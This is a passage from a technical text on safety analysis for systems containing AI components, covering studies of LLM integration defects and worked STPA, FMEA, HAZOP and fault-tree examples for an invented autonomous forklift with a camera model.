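Similar mismatches are common in ordinary software that uses a large language model. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 open-source applications as they stood in May 2024. Each combined a language model with a vector database, which finds stored passages related to a question for the application to add to the model's prompt. The researchers counted a failure as an integration failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without retraining the model or fixing other people's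 code.

The researchers collected more than 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320 defects by checking fixes or reproducing the fault, and grouped them into patterns. They then searched every application for more examples of each pattern. The work took about eight person-months and identified 546 defects in 18 patterns. Of the applications, 77% had more than three types of defect.

Many of the patterns correspond to entries in an interface inventory. Some could occur only in certain applications, so the totals in the table vary.

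| Inventory entry | Defect | Applications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and format | No check on the format of the model's input | 83 of 100 | A chatbot treated a scanned document as an empty file |
| Units and format | Output that the next part cannot use | 26 of 100 | A finance module expected one data format and sometimes received another |
| Size limit | Prompts that exceed the model's limit | 85 of 100 | An application sent the entire chat history with each request |
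| Update rate | Model and next step run at different speeds | 10 of 13 | The next step took 0.66 s and the model 0.82 s, so the software read an empty queue and crashed |
| Missing data | Poor handling of errors | 10 of 100 | An application showed only a general message when a database rejected its query |
| Override and access | Access to other users' data | 10 of 19 | An agent could read and change every file in a shared workspace |

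These figures measure how many applications contain a defect, not how often they fail or cause harm. Some defects, such as needlessly long answers, are mainly a nuisance. The sample excludes commercial software, and about 40% of the applications were less than a year old. The figure for overlong prompts may be out of date, since one example involved a limit of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) and newer models accept far more. Even so, Shao and colleagues' first recommendation is to specify clearly each part's inputs and expected behaviour.

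*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) extends these findings to AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions and operate other software. It analysed 385 faults from 40 projects. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data that did not have the structure the receiving part required. Changes in the outside software that a project depends on were second, at 21.9%. A team can catch mismatched data structures when it fills in the inventory, but changes in outside software happen later, so catching them requires someone to keep the inventory up to date.

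*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 407 fault reports about programs that connect language models to tools and data through a shared standard. About 88% of the classified faults concerned the connecting program's own setup, its tools or the application that launches it. That high share is unsurprising, since these programs exist to make connections. A more useful result is that two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed reported mishandling of a tool's response, the most widely encountered fault. This fault can occur even when the connection works and the tool runs, so an inventory should cover both the request and the response in every exchange.

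Such faults are also hard to trace afterwards. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 146 real defects and found that error messages often point to the place where software calls the model when the cause lies elsewhere. In one application, the question "what can you do?" set off a web search because the developers had not written a prompt for questions about the application itself, although the behaviour suggested a fault in the code that selects an agent. Prompts and configuration files therefore belong in the inventory alongside code.

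Software can correct some mismatches as they happen. *Comfrey* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking layer placed between the AI and the rest of an application. The layer detected 75.1% of potential integration failures and prevented 63.3%, with 8.4% overhead. According to the abstract of Shao's talk *From Empirical Study to Runtime Mitigation* (2026), it targets errors of format, syntax and repetition. It could repair a badly formatted answer, but a team would still have to decide how late an answer may arrive and whose files an agent may change.

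## Finding unsafe commands with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding which commands in a system could injure somebody, and when. An interface inventory does not show this; it records what each part of the system expects from the others. In STPA, an analyst looks at who or what commands each part and what information comes back, then asks how each command could be dangerous even if nothing has broken.

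Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. A team agrees on the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. Along the way, the team turns its findings into safety constraints, which state what the system must or must not do. Teams can analyse a finished design this way, but acting on the findings costs less earlier in development. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept. For a new AI component, the equivalent stage is before anyone gives it authority over existing equipment.

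### Losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system choose the losses. For the invented forklift, they choose three:

- L-1: injury or death of a person
- L-2: damage to goods, racks or the forklift
- L-3: a halt in deliveries

The engineers then describe the states of the whole system that could lead to these losses:

- H-1: the forklift is too close to a person or object to stop before contact (L-1, L-2)
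- H-2: the forklift or its load is unstable (L-1, L-2)
- H-3: the forklift stands still in an aisle that it could safely use (L-3)

The list omits brake failure because it is a cause of H-1, not a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the team has to define what is unsafe and "The forklift moves unsafely" leaves that undefined. They suggest combining some hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

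The engineers write a constraint by stating the opposite of a hazard, for example that the forklift must keep enough distance to stop before it touches anyone. They also need constraints for after a hazard has occurred. If a person is already too close, the forklift must still brake so that it hits them as slowly as possible. Uber's test car in Tempe did not meet this kind of constraint, because it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision.

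Constraints should not name a device yet, because "the forklift must detect people in its path" leaves more designs open than "the camera must detect people in the forklift's path".

### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what commands each part of a system and what feedback that part returns. Analysts put the controllers with the most authority at the top and draw commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. Each controller has a control algorithm, the rule by which it chooses commands, and a process model, its representation of what it controls. For a human controller, these are the person's procedures and understanding of the situation. A downward arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, and the part below may not receive it or carry it out.

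The table sets out the invented forklift's control structure.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Driving software | Start, pause or reroute a trip | Position, camera picture |
| Driving software | Motors, steering and forks | Speed, direction, fork height | Wheel speed, location, fork height |
| Worker in the aisle | Safety controller | Stop button | Sight and sound of the forklift |
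| Camera model | Safety controller | Confirm or cancel a stop | Camera image, scanner signal |
| Safety controller | Brakes | Stop, held until released | Scanner signal, model's answer, wheel speed |

Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw. Here, the safety controller commands the brakes but receives no data on fork height, so it cannot detect when a hard stop would tip a raised load. The camera model can cancel a stop but does not receive the forklift's speed or stopping distance.

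An analyst could reasonably draw the model's answer as feedback to the safety controller rather than as a command. Leveson and Thomas consider such mistakes minor, because a late or missing answer comes up again when the team looks for loss scenarios. A control structure also usually leaves out physical layout, which is a more serious limit. The diagram would not show that a rack hides one end of the aisle, so the team also needs a floor plan.

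### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that is hazardous in a given situation because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong duration. According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types are the only ones. For each unsafe control action, analysts record the controller, the command, the type, the situation and the resulting hazard.

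The situation must be described as it actually is, not as the controller represents it. "A person is crouching in the field" describes the situation, while "the model classifies the person as a pallet" explains the controller's error and so belongs in a loss scenario. The table separates the two for the hypothetical forklift's stop command.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Example of a loss scenario | Hazard | Constraint |
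|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not give the command | UCA-1: The safety controller does not stop the forklift when a person is crouching in the field | The camera model classes the person as a pallet and cancels the stop | H-1 | The controller must stop for a person in any posture |
| Gives the command | UCA-2: The safety controller applies the brakes at full strength when the forks hold a raised load | A worker steps out while the forks are up, and the controller has no signal for their height | H-2 | The controller must not brake harder than the load allows |
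| Gives it too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The safety controller gives the command more than 0.25 s after a person enters the field | The controller waits 0.4 s for the camera model | H-1 | The controller must begin braking within 0.25 s |
| Ends it too soon or holds it too long | UCA-4: The safety controller releases the brakes while a person is still in the field | The person bends down, and the model's next answer is "no person" | H-1 | The controller must hold the brakes until the field is empty |

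Each type can have several entries or none. For a command with a strength or direction, the team should also ask what happens if the command is too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. The team should keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. The worker in UCA-1 might reach the stop button in time, but STPA is a worst-case method, and having the button would not justify designing the controller to ignore a crouching person.

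UCA-2 conflicts with the other three entries, which all call for prompt, firm braking. A forklift begins to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds

*a* = *gx*/*h*

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), *x* is the distance from the front axle back to the combined centre of mass of truck and load, and *h* is the height of that centre. Suppose that *x* is 0.3 m. With the load low, *h* is 0.9 m and the forklift can brake at up to 3.3 m/s², well above its usual 2 m/s². With the load raised, *h* is 1.8 m and the limit falls to 1.6 m/s², so a normal stop would tip the forklift.

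Gentler braking also requires the forklift to be moving more slowly before anyone appears. At 1 m/s², a forklift travelling at 2 m/s needs 2.0 m to stop after the brakes act, but the protective field is only 1.5 m long. At 1.5 m/s, with braking that begins after 0.25 s, it stops in 0.375 + 1.125 = 1.5 m, exactly the length of the field. The engineers therefore need a signal for fork height and a new constraint on the driving software, which must keep the forklift below 1.5 m/s whenever its load is up. A team that examined only the camera model would have no reason to write that constraint.

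### From a loss scenario to a testable requirement

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could happen, or how a safe command could fail to work. For example, a wet floor could halve the forklift's deceleration, so it would need 2.0 m to brake from full speed even if the safety controller gave the stop command immediately.

When the command itself is unsafe, Leveson and Thomas look for four general causes: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality. In one of their aircraft examples, a plane has landed and its automatic braking should begin, but the anti-skid function briefly makes the wheel-speed signal read zero. The brake controller therefore registers the plane as stopped and does not brake.

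They warn against listing single causes, such as "sensor fault" or "delay", instead of writing a scenario. A list doesn't show how several ordinary events combine, so the scenario for UCA-4 on the invented forklift needs a full account.

Suppose that after each stop, the safety controller requests a new output from the camera model once a second and releases the brakes when the output is "no person". A worker steps in front of the forklift to pick up a fallen box. The model detects the worker, and the forklift stops. The worker then bends down behind the box, and the model's next output is "no person". The controller treats this as proof that the field is empty and releases the brakes. The driving software still has an instruction to travel at 2 m/s, so the forklift moves towards the worker.

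The scanner has detected an object the whole time. The flaw is in the controller's process model, which equates "no person recognised" with "nothing there". The constraint in the table, to hold the brakes until the field is empty, becomes testable once the engineers decide which signal counts as empty and for how long:

- **Requirement:** After a stop, the safety controller shall hold the brakes until the scanner has reported a clear field continuously for 2 s, whatever the camera model reports.
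- **Test:** Place a crouching dummy 0.5 m in front of the stopped forklift and send the controller the answer "no person" for 60 s. The brakes must hold. Remove the dummy. The brakes must not release for another 2 s.

At 25 readings a second, 2 s is 50 clear readings in a row, so a single stray reading cannot release the brakes. Engineers can run the test without judging how well the model recognises people, because they supply the wrong answer themselves. The requirement can contribute to L-3, because if the worker leaves the box in the aisle, the forklift waits until somebody moves it.

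The engineers record that the requirement comes from UCA-4, which leads to H-1 and L-1. If someone later proposes cutting the 2 s wait, a reviewer can see what the wait protects against.

### When the controller is learned

An engineer can read the safety controller's program and find the line that releases the brakes, but nobody can read the camera model in the same way. Its rule is a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and an engineer can't find one that specifies which postures the model will mistake for a pallet. Its process model, if it can be said to have one, is part of the same numbers.

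Much of STPA still works when the component is an AI model. An unsafe control action describes a command and a real situation, so an analyst can write UCA-1 without knowing how the model reaches its answers. Loss scenarios are harder because the analyst would normally study the control algorithm to write them. One response is to assume that the model can give any answer at any time and to put the constraint on another part of the system, as the requirement for UCA-4 does.

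That approach also solves UCA-3. The safety controller could begin braking 0.1 s after the scanner detects any object, and only then let the camera model cancel the stop. If the object is a person, the forklift stops in the original 1.2 m. If it is only plastic wrap, the forklift slows from 2 m/s to 1.2 m/s during the 0.4 s that the model needs, then speeds up again, losing a little time.

UCA-1 remains, however, because a model that misclassifies a crouching worker as a pallet will still cancel the stop. As long as the model can cancel the stop, its errors can affect safety, and the team has to run experiments to find them.

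Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, built a version of STPA around such experiments for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Their simulated drone had to deliver a package in a forest without coming within 0.25 m of an obstacle. It learned the whole flight as one task, so it had no separate "avoid the tree" command to put in a control structure. The researchers therefore divided the flight into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and treated obstacle avoidance as if it were a command. They listed four unsafe control actions for it, then changed the wind and the obstacles to see when the drone failed.

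| Wind speed | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most failures to avoidance that was too weak or too strong. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in its training. They also added training in stronger winds but left the results for later work.

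The experiments reveal a weakness that a test in calm air would miss, but the proposed limit is too generous. Even in calm air, the drone sometimes came within 0.25 m of the tree, which the researchers had defined as a hazard. They counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash. The calm-air test also had only 20 flights, and a drone that crashed in 14% of flights would still complete 20 in a row without crashing about one time in 20.

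### Other adaptations for AI

Other researchers have kept closer to the original method. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a linear regression model that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system and a model that generates images from text. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a company that uses a highly capable language model for its own research.

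*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prototype robot whose two arms hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. The robot is meant for patients with little upper-body strength, whom staff cannot support by hand because of the radiation. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels.

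| Study | What it changed | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Losses include harm to anything a stakeholder values; the guideline is for people without safety training | The main steps worked for all three systems with a few adaptations |
| Mylius | The system includes the whole company and its staff | 6 losses and 18 hazards, with a detailed analysis of 1 hazard |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Phases of a flight replace the control structure; experiments reveal loss scenarios | 4 unsafe control actions for one phase; success fell from 100% to 40% as wind increased |
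| Stefanakos and colleagues | STPA covers only the actions of patients and radiographers; a second method covers the robot | 7 recurring user errors across 8 steps of the procedure |
| Flehmig and colleagues | The AI component advises operators and has no authority over the emergency shutdown | An average error of about 1.8 percentage points in forecast hydrogen concentration |

The mammography project is the clearest example of an analysis changing a design. For the robot's own behaviour, Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, a method for checking whether each step could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. One of the 19 original requirements was that the robot respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. After the SHARD analysis, the robot must first check that the patient is ready and correctly positioned, and the one-second limit applies only after that. Without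 this check, the robot could have moved a patient who was not ready, even though a fast response had looked like a safety feature.

Their STPA tables separate radiographers' errors from patients' errors. A radiographer might trigger the X-ray before the patient is still, or a patient might move before the robot's arms have returned to rest. The errors cluster in the steps where the robot estimates the patient's posture and moves its arms, so the team called for a settling period after each change of posture and a pause when the patient moves unexpectedly. These measures reduce the need for perfect timing by people who may be anxious, tired or in pain.

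In the hydrogen project, the model's forecasts are supposed to help operators act before a conventional emergency shutdown is needed. The shutdown closes the valves when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the lowest concentration that can burn. The forecasts' average error of 1.8 percentage points is large compared with that limit, which is a strong reason to keep the shutdown independent of them. Flehmig and colleagues also developed the model with data from an open-ended channel, not a ship's fuel compartment.

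The separation does not remove every unsafe command. An operator could wait too long because a forecast looks reassuring. The model and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor might cause errors in both. An analyst would have to include the operator and the sensors in the control structure to find these scenarios.

The evidence from the two broader studies is more limited. Rismani and colleagues list several benefits, including a traceable link between a harm and the people who can prevent it. They base this on their own experience doing the analyses, and four people tried an early draft of the guideline. Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured workshops may miss, but an example built around one hazard cannot show how often it does so. Both studies show that analysts can apply STPA to modern AI, but neither measures whether the systems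 became safer.

### Where the method goes wrong

A control structure drawn from design documents shows how people are supposed to work. Suppose night-shift workers at the invented warehouse switch off the forklift's scanner to get past loose plastic wrap. The table of controllers above lists only a stop button for the worker, so nobody would ask what happens if a worker turns off the scanner or forgets to turn it back on. The first sign might be records showing that the scanner stops the forklift 30 times on every day shift and almost never at night.

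Leveson and Thomas describe a real case from Nathaniel Peper's master's thesis. An aircraft manufacturer was introducing large motorised vehicles that workers steer with a handheld control. Scanners were supposed to stop a vehicle before it hit anything, but workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners when faults kept them from finishing their work on time. The vehicle could run with its scanners off, and nothing warned the next driver, who would still expect it to stop.

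The analysis team included people from operations and maintenance as well as engineers. One proposal was to allow the workaround of switching the scanners off, but have lights or a tone warn everyone nearby. The team also considered motors that stop when they meet unexpected resistance, which would limit the harm if the scanners were off or missed an obstacle. Once analysts know about a workaround, they can add it to the control structure as a command and examine it like any other.

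Another difficulty is the number of results. The invented forklift's control structure has ten commands, so checking each for four types of unsafe control action gives the team 40 boxes to fill. If the team finds two unsafe control actions per box and three loss scenarios per action, it has 240 scenarios. A manager who receives them in no particular order may start with the easiest or not deal with any of them.

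Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple control structure, adding detail gradually and ranking results by the losses they lead to. Ranking by loss helps less when most entries lead to the same loss, as with the forklift's stop command, where all four entries can end in injury. Stefanakos and colleagues rated each of their SHARD results from "high" to "annoyance" by how serious and immediate the harm would be. Teams can also begin with changes that prevent several scenarios at once.

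STPA takes time even when the scope is small. Peper's team of eight spent about 300 hours over three weeks, most of it in individual or small meetings. Mylius cites a pilot project at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is Google's judgement in hindsight about its own incidents, but it suggests that a limited analysis can be worth the effort.

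The results also depend on the analysts. The four types of unsafe control action may be complete, but the analysts have to think of the situations, such as a person crouching. Gaps show up as vague entries, as entries that describe a result ("brakes late and hits a worker") instead of a situation, and as types that the team has not really considered. The drone study has a gap of the last kind, because its entry for commands that end too soon or last too long is about avoidance that is too weak, which Leveson and Thomas would put under commands that a controller gives. The table therefore has no entry for a drone that turns back towards its route before it has passed the tree.

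Training helps people do STPA well. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes a course with about 40 hours of practical instruction and 25 certification criteria, and rates analyses from an introductory session of under 5.5 hours as superficial. Not everyone on a team needs the full course. A trained student led Peper's colleagues, who were new to STPA, through the analysis, although the student knew little about the factory's new process. A second group can then review the tables for missing situations. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the work.

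Finally, STPA does not estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas leave them out deliberately because, they argue, nobody can know the likelihood of a software-related hazard before the design exists, and often not afterwards. In their experience, project teams have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even when there were reasonable scenarios for them. They mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

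The objection is sound for early guesses, but a team that adds a learned model can measure some of the model's errors and needs the results to decide how much authority to give it. In the earlier invented figures, the camera model misses 5% of people in reflective vests. If people in vests enter the forklift's field 20 times a shift, the model misses one of them per shift on average. The entry for UCA-1 would be the same if this happened once in ten years. Analysts can record the measured rate and test conditions beside the entry, and keep the entry even when the rate is low. At one miss per shift, the engineers should not let the model cancel a stop.

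## Tracing component failures with FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees

STPA starts from commands and leaves out probabilities. Engineers who want to know what happens when a particular part fails, or how often two safeguards will fail together, usually turn to older methods. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an analyst takes one part at a time and traces the effects of each possible failure up to the whole system. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. In a Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a team uses short prompts, such as "late" and "more", to imagine how a process could depart from its design.

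### FMEA and its scores

An analyst using FMEA divides the system into parts, writes down what each part is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. An effect at one level becomes a failure at the next. For example, dust on a lens blurs the image, and the blurred image makes a model miss a worker.

The analyst then scores each failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses scales from 1 to 5 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity runs from no impact to catastrophe, and occurrence from a probability of 0.01% to 50%. In the paper's worked examples, a high detection score means that tests and reviews will probably overlook the cause. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 125, which helps a team decide what to fix first.

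Here is one row for the invented forklift:

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Misses a worker in a reflective vest | Few vests in the training images | The controller cancels the stop and the forklift hits the worker | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |

The occurrence rating is 4 because the model misses 5% of people in vests, and a 4 on this scale means about 10%. The detection rating is 4 because the test images also contain few vests.

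Multiplying the scores treats them as quantities, but they are only ranks. A failure with an occurrence score of 5 is 5,000 times as likely as one with a score of 1 (50% against 0.01%), yet its product is only five times as large. A low score in one column can also hide a high score in another. A possibly fatal failure with scores of 5, 1 and 4 has a product of 20, as does a harmless one with scores of 1, 4 and 5.

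Sulaman and colleagues ran into this problem when they analysed a car's collision avoidance system. An attacker who impersonates a measuring device could make the system unsafe, so they gave this failure a severity of 5, but its low occurrence score brought the product down to 15. A failed warning display had a severity of only 3 but a product of 18. They call the product misleading in such cases.

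The detection score can also mislead. If the forklift's engineers added many vests to their test images, they could lower the score from 4 to 2, which would halve the product to 40. But the model would miss just as many workers until somebody retrained it or changed the design. It is safer to sort the rows by severity and use the product only to order rows of equal severity.

FMEA also covers one cause at a time and starts from a failure. The camera model's 0.4 s delay is within its specification, so it might not get a row. An analyst could add the failure "responds too late", but would have to know what delay is too long, which depends on the brakes.

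### HAZOP for a learned model

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with one function, and combines guide words with the attributes of each node. For example, the guide word "late" and the attribute "answer" make the deviation "late answer". The team then looks for the hazard each deviation could create, its causes and possible remedies.

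The table applies five guide words to the answer from the invented forklift's camera model.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The model gives no answer | Its computer restarts | The controller waits 0.4 s before braking | Brake first, then wait for the model |
| Late | The answer takes more than 0.15 s | The model needs 0.4 s for each image | The forklift can reach a person before it stops | Brake first, then wait for the model |
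| More | The model reports people more often than they appear | Plastic wrap looks like a vest | Needless stops | Train the model on images of wrap |
| Part of | The answer covers only part of the field | Dust on one side of the lens | The forklift does not stop for a worker on that side | Check that the camera can see a fixed mark on each side |
| Other than | The model takes a crouching worker for a pallet | Few crouching people in the training images | The controller cancels the stop | Do not let the model cancel a stop |

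The "late" row reveals the delay only because the team compares the model's response time with the 0.15 s that the old equipment allows. Under the model's own specification, 0.4 s would be on time and the team would find no deviation. HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise from departures from the design intent, so the result depends on which specification the team uses to define that intent.

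A table like this describes a bad answer but gives little information about how training produced it. Qi, Conmy and colleagues address this in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* with a HAZOP-like method called HILLS. It has three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

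At the system level, Qi and colleagues use the guide word "no" to identify the hazard of a camera that sends no data, which could put the vehicle on an erratic course. One remedy is a separate acoustic guidance system. At the development level, some guide words get new meanings. "Less", for example, refers to too little data instead of too little liquid, as it might in chemical engineering. They also add words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. A wrong label on a training image can lower the model's accuracy, which they call a latent hazard because it can't hurt anyone directly. Inside the model, they examine groups of layers and find, for example, that unsuitable settings can discard part of the image.

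For the forklift, a team could start with a missed worker at the system level, then apply the guide word "less" to the training data and find the shortage of vests. The team might not need to look inside the model. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies are easier at the higher levels, so a team can stop once it has dealt with every hazard there.

HILLS is weakest at connecting its levels. Qi and colleagues look for matching guide words, such as "no action" in the vehicle and "no localisation" in the model, but acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. They also propose a network of probabilities to link causes and remedies, but the numbers they give are only illustrative. Their single case study does not compare HILLS with ordinary HAZOP, so it can't show how many extra hazards the added levels reveal.

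### Hazards from accurate answers

A learned model can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate, and an inaccurate output can be harmless, because safety has a separate threshold from accuracy. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a model's contributions to hazards by whether the output was accurate, meaning close to the true or best answer, and whether the developers expected it.

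| Category | Example from Smith and colleagues | Invented forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance from old lane markings and leaves its lane | The model correctly reports that nobody is there, the controller cancels the stop, and the forklift hits a pallet |
| Expected with error | Unnoticed sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is | The model misses people at the rate its tests predicted |
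| Unexpected and accurate | A drone turns left to avoid an aircraft, its best move by its training, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | The model correctly recognises a worker while the forks are up, and the hard stop tips the load |
| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | The model misses workers in vests, which nobody included in its tests |

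An analyst needs the first category for cases like the pallet. The camera model is only required to recognise people, so even a model that did this perfectly would let the forklift drive into a pallet.

Smith and colleagues expect developers to prevent many of the expected contributions through better training data, training objectives and tests. For the unexpected ones, they rely more on monitoring during operation and on safeguards elsewhere in the system. They intend the categories to supplement FMEA and do not claim to cover every case. They also do not cover interactions between components, although they recognise that a component's contribution often depends on these interactions. The pallet and tipping-load hazards both depend on what the safety controller does with a correct answer, so the forklift's engineers would also need their control structure to find them.

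### A fault tree for the forklift

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. An analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and joins its causes with logical gates. Any one cause is enough at an OR gate, while all the causes must occur together at an AND gate. The analyst keeps dividing causes until only basic events remain, then looks for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. If a minimal cut set contains only one basic event, the system has no backup against that event.

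Suppose that the invented forklift's camera model misses 1 person in 1,000 and its scanner misses 1 in 10,000. The top event is "the forklift does not brake for a person in its field". In the engineers' design, the scanner must detect an object and the camera model must confirm a person, so a miss by either is enough. This is an OR gate. With *c* for the camera model's miss rate and *s* for the scanner's, and with independent misses, the combined rate is

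*c* + *s* − *cs* = 0.001 + 0.0001 − 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1.1 misses per 1,000 people, eleven times as many as with the scanner alone. If everyone in the warehouse wears a reflective vest and the model misses 5% of them, the miss rate is about 500 times the scanner's.

Now suppose that either sensor can stop the forklift. Detection then fails only if both miss the person, so the fault tree joins the two misses with an AND gate. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other no more likely, the rate is *cs* = 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. But dust in the air could blind both sensors at once. If 1% of the camera model's misses share a cause with a scanner miss, both sensors miss at least 0.01 × 0.001 of the people, or 1 in 100,000.

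The last column assumes that 20 people enter the field per shift.

| Arrangement | People missed | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 1 in 10,000 | 500 shifts |
| Both must detect | 1.1 in 1,000 | About 45 shifts |
| Either can stop it, independent misses | 1 in 10 million | 500,000 shifts |
| Either can stop it, 1% of camera misses shared | At least 1 in 100,000 | At most 5,000 shifts |

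A shared cause behind 1% of the camera model's misses therefore makes the last arrangement a hundred times worse than the simple multiplication predicts. A better model may not help, because if retraining removed nine-tenths of its misses but none of those caused by dust, the combined rate would still be about 1 in 100,000. Cleaning the sensors or mounting them in different places could do more. The engineers should also check whether the two sensors share a power supply, a bracket or a maintenance schedule. Ariane 5's two reference units were an extreme case, because they ran identical software and shared all its errors.

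Aircraft engineers treat checking for common causes of failure as a separate task. *Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) lists common-cause analysis beside FMEA and fault trees among the tools in aerospace guidelines. A team that multiplies two failure rates without this analysis is assuming that the failures are independent, which is the most important question to check. A rate of 1 in 10 million is also far too low to confirm with an ordinary test.

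The forklift's fault tree has two other limits. First, it covers missed people but not late stops. To include late stops, the engineers would have to change the top event to "the forklift does not stop in time" and add a branch for the model's delay. In their design, that branch has a probability of 1 for a person standing at the edge of the field, so the detection rates no longer matter in that case. Second, if either sensor can stop the forklift, it will again stop for loose plastic wrap, and the tree doesn't show whether the added safety justifies those false stops. It does show how much safety the engineers give up when they let the model cancel a stop.

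### Comparisons with STPA

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students in three groups. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote, not hazards.

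| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

The groups took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and wrote 36% more requirements. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to use. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they show how much each method contributed to the combined list, not how close it came to finding everything. Each method had only three analyses, and the researchers did not weight the requirements by importance. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also caution that students may not represent professionals.

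Sulaman and colleagues found a smaller difference. One of them had already used STPA on the collision avoidance system, and another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA to the same design. The STPA analysis produced 22 hazards and the FMEA analysis 21, and by the researchers' estimate both took about the same time. According to their detailed mapping, 11 hazards came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. (A diagram in the same study gives 9 for STPA, because two of its hazards each match two from FMEA.)

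The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially missing or delayed messages. Only the FMEA analyst found the impersonating attacker and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Because only one person used each method, these differences could come from the methods or the analysts, and the FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience. Still, either analysis alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 distinct hazards.

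Other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. In a study of a Japanese cargo spacecraft, analysts using STPA found all the causes in the existing fault trees and added others. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. The evidence supports using STPA for hazards that involve software and communication, but gives little reason to drop FMEA. Neither the student experiment nor the collision avoidance study focused on a learned model or measured accidents.

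### Language models as assistants

All these methods take time, but a language model can list many hazards in minutes. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They had not anticipated one of the hazards, that the chatbot might recommend trails in dangerous conditions.

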